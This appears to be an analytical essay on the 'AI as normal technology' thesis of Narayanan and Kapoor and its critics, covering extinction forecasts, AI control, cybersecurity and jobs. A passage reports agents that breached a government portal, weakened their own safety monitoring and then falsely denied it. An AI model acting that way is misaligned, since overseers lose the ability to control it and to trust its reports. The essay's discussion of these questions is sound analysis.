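A small change in the estimated probability of extinction can greatly change the expected number of deaths. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which could justify almost any policy, while a 0.01% chance is an expected loss of 800,000. If people also count everyone who might ever be born, even a minute probability outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss is infinite.

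Their conclusion is narrower than their tone suggests. They say that governments should not use extinction forecasts to justify restrictions on AI development, and should choose policies that do some good "even if the risk is negligible". They do not claim that the risk is zero or want governments to ignore it. They also still want forecasts of more ordinary things, such as AI's effect on jobs.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, singled out the word "negligible". She argued that people understand such words very differently and that numbers make it easier to see where they disagree. She imagined one person who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. After an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day, the first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of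 existential risk to one in a thousand, while the second, who had expected the attack, barely changes theirs.

Her example contains a mistake that helps her argument. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, so the first person could not consistently have started at one in a million. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had called the risk "very small" instead of giving numbers. She also pointed to the war in Ukraine, where Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a Russian invasion from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% two weeks before it happened. But Narayanan and Kapoor already agree that forecasting works for geopolitical events on a short horizon, like this one.

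A reader made a simpler objection in a comment on the July essay. Narayanan and Kapoor end the essay by saying that restrictions on AI development "are likely to increase x-risk". The reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies should have to work when the risk is negligible but not when it is high. The objection is hard to answer, because their argument against p(doom) doesn't support the claim that restrictions increase the risk. They promised their reasons in a later essay, and the reason Narayanan had given Matsakis, that restrictions concentrate power, is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation.

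Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the stakes are so high that nobody should conclude there is nothing to worry about without very strong evidence. In his *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which is not a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, he says that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend. He adds that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, so governments cannot wait until the danger is obvious.

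Bengio's argument doesn't depend on a p(doom) estimate, so criticism of extinction forecasts doesn't refute it. He compares AI companies to drug companies before modern regulation, when the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Democracies now require drug companies to show that a product is safe before selling it, so precaution is more common in ordinary policy than Narayanan told Marketplace. But drug companies can run trials, while there is no agreed test for showing that superintelligence is safe. A rule requiring such proof could therefore become an indefinite ban, the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor think governments must justify.

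### Bad people or bad machines

Narayanan told Matsakis that any risks from very powerful AI would come sooner "from people directing AI to do bad things" than from AI developing agency on its own. He found it horrifying that companies speculated about rogue AI while hackers could trick their existing models.

He wanted society to prepare for misuse by strengthening its defences, because he thought making the technology itself safe would not work. He told Marketplace that a computer no criminal could misuse would have to run only government-approved programs, and that generative AI is as general-purpose as a computer. He thought AI might make a bioterrorist's work perhaps 10% faster, as it does for other knowledge workers, without making anything newly possible. People could already create dangerous pathogens in laboratories, and in his view governments had done too little about it. He hoped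 worry about AI would push governments to improve pandemic prevention, which would help however the next outbreak started.

The argument depends on the 10%, which was an offhand figure. If AI lets more people attempt an attack, defences that were adequate against a few experts may fail. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves later wrote that AI "may lower some information barriers", though an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

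The order of events that Narayanan expected has not held up well either. During 2026 OpenAI published a series of cases in which its own agents had misbehaved. In one, an agent breached an Australian government health portal. In two others, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Nobody had directed these agents to do harm, so "people directing AI to do bad things" does not describe what happened, and Narayanan's complaint that fears of rogue AI rest on purely theoretical examples is out of date. Still, none of these cases shows an AI with a lasting plan against people.

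Misuse and loss of control also call for some of the same defences. A hospital that keeps its backups offline can recover from an attack whether a criminal gang or a runaway agent caused it. This is a good argument for resilience, whichever danger is greater.

### Attackers and defenders

Narayanan was most confident about resilience in cybersecurity. In a Princeton lecture in March 2025, published in Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, he addressed the worry that machines would become better than people at finding software flaws. He said this had already happened 10 or 20 years earlier, and that automated tools had "often helped defenders more than attackers" because developers used them to fix bugs before releasing their programs. He thought that AI had in many cases left the balance between attackers and defenders unchanged.

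The emergency repair of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, partly supports his view. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI. But word of the flaws leaked early, and several large organisations restricted access to their sites while they installed the fixes. In the first days attackers broke into a researcher's decoy servers, though nobody reported mass attacks. The defenders found the flaws first, but their advantage depended on thousands of site owners installing the fixes before attackers with AI could exploit the flaws.

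In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows how far attacks have advanced, but not whether they would succeed against a well-run security team. Many real organisations have no such team, so the test may be fairly realistic for them.

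By then Kapoor and Narayanan had become less sure of the balance between attackers and defenders. They wrote in May 2026 that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance", and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They compared it to the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Defenders eventually recovered, but they admit that the transition was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage.

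### The argument over "extraordinary" measures

That admission comes from *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the two wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had discussed the view of AI as a "normal technology" that they set out in 2025. He accepted their argument that AI would change the job market slowly, but he thought its dangers were different because new abilities emerge that even the developers do not foresee. He concluded that governments might have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

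Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their argument about jobs does not apply to misuse, because an attacker can use a new technology at once, while an employer needs years to reorganise around it. They oppose Thompson on other grounds. They call a measure more extraordinary, and would demand more justification for it, the more it rests on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not rule out precaution altogether.

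Their main objection is that keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands will not work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and controlling it has still taken treaties, inspectors and sometimes military force. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to maintain that gap would have to license models, then perhaps restrict online access to them, then perhaps control where researchers travel. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop.

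Some of this is a slippery-slope argument, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat every step as equally bad. They call export controls on chips modest, and they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also note that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later lifted most of those limits, and encryption made online banking possible. The example shows that governments can misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses. It is a weaker guide to AI, because encryption mainly protects its users, while an agent that can break into networks is a weapon.

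Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they do not think the US federal government is good at any of these. The recent effort they could cite to coordinate against cyber risks was a letter from members of Congress. A restriction on a few companies is much easier to impose. Even if it provides only a few months' delay, that could matter a good deal to a government that uses the time to protect its hospitals and power grids, though little to one that does nothing. The case for resilience is therefore also a case for some short delays.

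## What does "AI as normal technology" claim, and how do safety researchers dispute it?

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions because they think AI is a powerful technology of a familiar kind, which society will absorb over decades. They published this view in April 2025 in "AI as normal technology", but Narayanan had already expressed parts of it on the book tour.

### Remarks on the tour

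According to Liron Shapira of Doom Debates, Narayanan called AI "normal technology like the internet" in his September 2024 Nonzero interview with Wright, though the wording may be Shapira's paraphrase. Shapira, who is an advocate rather than a researcher, made episodes reacting to that interview and to one of Kapoor's.

In early October Narayanan told Lambert that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, "puts a speed limit on innovation". He argued that a company can enlarge a model in relative isolation, but to make the model useful, the company has to release it to perhaps a hundred users, learn from the mistakes, and improve it until a thousand can use it. Self-driving cars developed this way, and he was at least 90% confident that many other fields would too. Lambert thought digital products would spread faster than cars. Narayanan suspected that they disagreed about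 how much of medicine or law is purely digital.

He had also changed his mind about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. A few years earlier, he had thought it obvious that this would amount to AGI. Now he thought recursive self-improvement would be easy to reach compared with getting from there to AGI.

### From a method to an economy

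*AI as Normal Technology* is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mean the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They describe AI as a tool and nothing like a separate species. They predict that its economic effects will take decades, as those of electricity did. They also think people can and should stay in control of it, without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. The prescription makes the prediction harder to test, because if AI turns out badly, they can say people ignored the advice.

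The prediction depends on separating steps that people often treat as one. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these steps with an example. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, and this is the only step that benchmarks measure. Companies then turn the method into a product, such as an AI code editor, and individuals begin to make simple apps with it. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each step has its own obstacles: researchers concentrate on fashionable ideas, products are unreliable, users need time to learn, and organisations are slow to change.

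The last step can take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

The authors see a similar pattern in early AI use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a large gain of 25% for each hour of use, but the total was small because people used AI for so few hours.

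They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. AlphaZero could learn this quickly because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because developers could not safely expand the tests any faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced but people still run things, and most human work consists of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. They accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely. They divide the path to disaster into two steps, in which AI systems first gain power through their capabilities and then use it against human interests. Alignment research, which tries to give AI goals that suit people, concentrates on the second step. Narayanan and Kapoor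 would rather prevent the first by auditing AI systems, monitoring them and restricting what they can access. Their policy of resilience also includes protecting the free press and training workers, and they want governments to help useful AI spread.

### Six objections

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. A few months after the essay, the group disputed six of the essay's positions in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and predicted that recursive self-improvement would begin within 2 to 10 years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) declined to reply point by point because they expected the two sides to talk past each other. The last column of the table combines the replies they did give with arguments they had already made in the essay.

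| Position in the essay | AI Futures Project's objection | Narayanan and Kapoor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | The boldest users set the pace | Many people use AI, but not for much of their work |
| The outside world limits the speed of progress | AI may learn from less data and speed up AI research | Better AI design cannot remove obstacles outside the lab |
| Superintelligence is incoherent or impossible | Nothing suggests that human ability is the limit | AI is one of the tools that raise human ability |
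| People can control AI without aligning it | Control works only while AI is about as able as people | Control does not look especially hard |
| Catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk | The category is arbitrary, and uncertainty does not justify inaction | Nobody can justify a probability for it |
| Planning for a more distant future is futile | People regret not acting earlier on slow crises | Resilience prepares society for surprises |

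Both sides have good numbers on adoption. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Such surveys include people who use AI only a little, so AI use could still take up a small share of working hours. The group answers that hours are a poor measure of influence, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. It cares most about use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, which is a serious gap because the essay also tries to calm fears of an arms race.

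The AI Futures Project's objection about speed limits compares self-driving cars with teenagers, who learn to drive in a few months. The project concludes that self-driving cars took two decades because AI learns inefficiently, which may change. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles disagreed, noting that beginners steer correctly without instruction even though the movements are counterintuitive. Beginners may therefore have evolved skills that AI lacks. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that AI needs decades.

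The group compares intelligence to size when discussing superintelligence. It is unclear whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people's abilities depend more on their tools than on their biology. They had also made a testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events.

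That prediction has narrowly held so far. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by 20 points. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor make the prediction harder to refute by saying that AI improves the human side too. If a human team is allowed to copy an AI's forecast, no AI can beat it by much.

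The AI Futures Project accepts control as a temporary measure. It thinks ordinary security would work about as well against a much more capable AI as a good password would against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The group compares alignment to a spy agency's need to make sure its own staff are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That looks overconfident after OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring in 2026.

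Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when further research might show that it is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. They don't put nuclear war in this category, but the AI Futures Project points out that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well. It also notes that in early March 2020, some people thought a COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about. This objection is a good one, because a government has to decide how much to prepare for a risk even while research might still show that it is zero.

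The two sides agree on many policies, including transparency rules, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

### What would change their minds

In the month the essay came out, Narayanan discussed it with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* They looked for observations that would help decide between their views. Cotra feared that companies would train AI on games, simulations and their own internal work until it could learn almost any job quickly, then release it into a world that had no experience with weaker versions. Narayanan agreed that if skills transferred this well, that would be evidence against his idea of a speed limit.

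He named other evidence that would shift his view. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. A general personal assistant that worked well out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would also be a big shift, as would proof that AI companies were letting AI lead teams and move significant sums of money. If a trial found that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox, he could accept "some version of a pause", as long as freely downloadable models were not just as capable.

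Narayanan also said he would consider where to slow AI down if it began to help cyberattackers more than defenders. He saw no sign of that in 2025. A year later, he and Kapoor wrote that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, so this condition may be the closest to being met.

Cotra was less specific about what would reassure her. She said she would feel safer if AI turned out to need billions of examples for each job, because harms would then appear on a small scale first and people could practise dealing with them.

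Cotra noticed that she and Narayanan were asking different questions. Narayanan was thinking about when AI would have changed the whole economy, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms. Cotra was thinking about where the first disaster might happen, and one reckless user or company is enough to cause one. Slow diffusion, though good evidence about economy-wide change, is therefore weak evidence about the first disaster.

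### A misleading name

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media were normal technologies, and their social effects surprised nearly everyone. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have signalled that they oppose treating AI as an exception. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* thought the name was "probably a misnomer", or at least very easy to misread. Narayanan had told Cotra that he expected company heads to eventually defer many decisions to AI, which few people would call normal.

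The thesis is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a "very weak claim" about the long causal chain between AI capabilities and their effects on society, and say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt it. That is reasonable for a claim about diffusion, but it means that slow progress cannot support the thesis either. They admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong that repeats many of the AI Futures Project's points, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking.

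Audrey Watters, a critic of technology in education, objects from the opposite side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she thinks that warnings of superintelligence vastly exaggerate what AI can do. But she also rejects the word "normal", because it makes AI look like the next step in inevitable progress and hides the corporate and military interests behind it. Her criticism is partly unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. Still, Narayanan has said of AI's transformation of the economy that "we will definitely get there", which leaves little room for a society to decide against it.

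### The position in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He and Kapoor had said in the guide that their thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, and that the field was "nowhere close" to this. By the time of the keynote, he thought companies could achieve self-improvement in the lab.

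He was still "not particularly losing sleep over it". He argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are distinct and that none implies another. Gains in speed and cost are easy to check, so an AI might make its successor faster and cheaper without matching the creativity of the world's researchers. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. He also thought today's models could transform the economy, given a couple of decades of adoption.

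Narayanan said in the talk that language models seemed nowhere close to the famous leaps of scientific discovery, a claim that soon became outdated. In October an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refuted a central assumption of computer science, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Narayanan's distinction between checkable and uncheckable work has held up better, since a computer can check a proof. But the result shows that AI can make a creative leap when the answer is checkable, even if nobody can score creativity itself.

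Klein (2026) interviewed Narayanan in October for *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of his *New York Times* podcast, and called the essay "extremely influential". The episode's title matches the essay's argument that what matters is an AI's power to change its surroundings, not its intelligence.

A month later Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani founded STABL, a non-profit research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. If clinical trials slow down new medicines, for example, they want to ask how to make the trials faster. They plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. In the first, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis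 and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

### Evidence from the AI companies

METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. This is strong evidence that AI now accelerates its own development, as the AI Futures Project expected, but it does not show that AI can do the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge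 how close the company is to the kind of delegation that Narayanan told Cotra would change his views.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress that October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That looks a lot like the future in which people's work is to control AI. But the October finding may already be out of date. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

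### Evidence from the job market

Narayanan argued in his keynote that AI isn't replacing software engineers, because coding and debugging were only about a third of their work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the job takes 70% as long. Demand for software also rises as it gets cheaper. He pointed out that employment of radiologists has grown despite predictions that AI would replace them. When he and his colleagues examined layoffs that companies blamed on AI, they found that every company was under financial pressure.

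AI's effect on jobs may show up in hiring rather than layoffs, however. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). They attributed the gap to hires that employers never made, and named AI only as a possible cause. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

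Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total employment. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that something else is at least partly responsible.

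These studies fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of gradual change better than they fit a sudden collapse in employment. But gradual change can still be hard on people just starting work. If companies stop hiring beginners because AI can do the simple tasks, fewer people will gain the experience to supervise AI later, and Narayanan and Kapoor's vision of future work depends on people with that experience.
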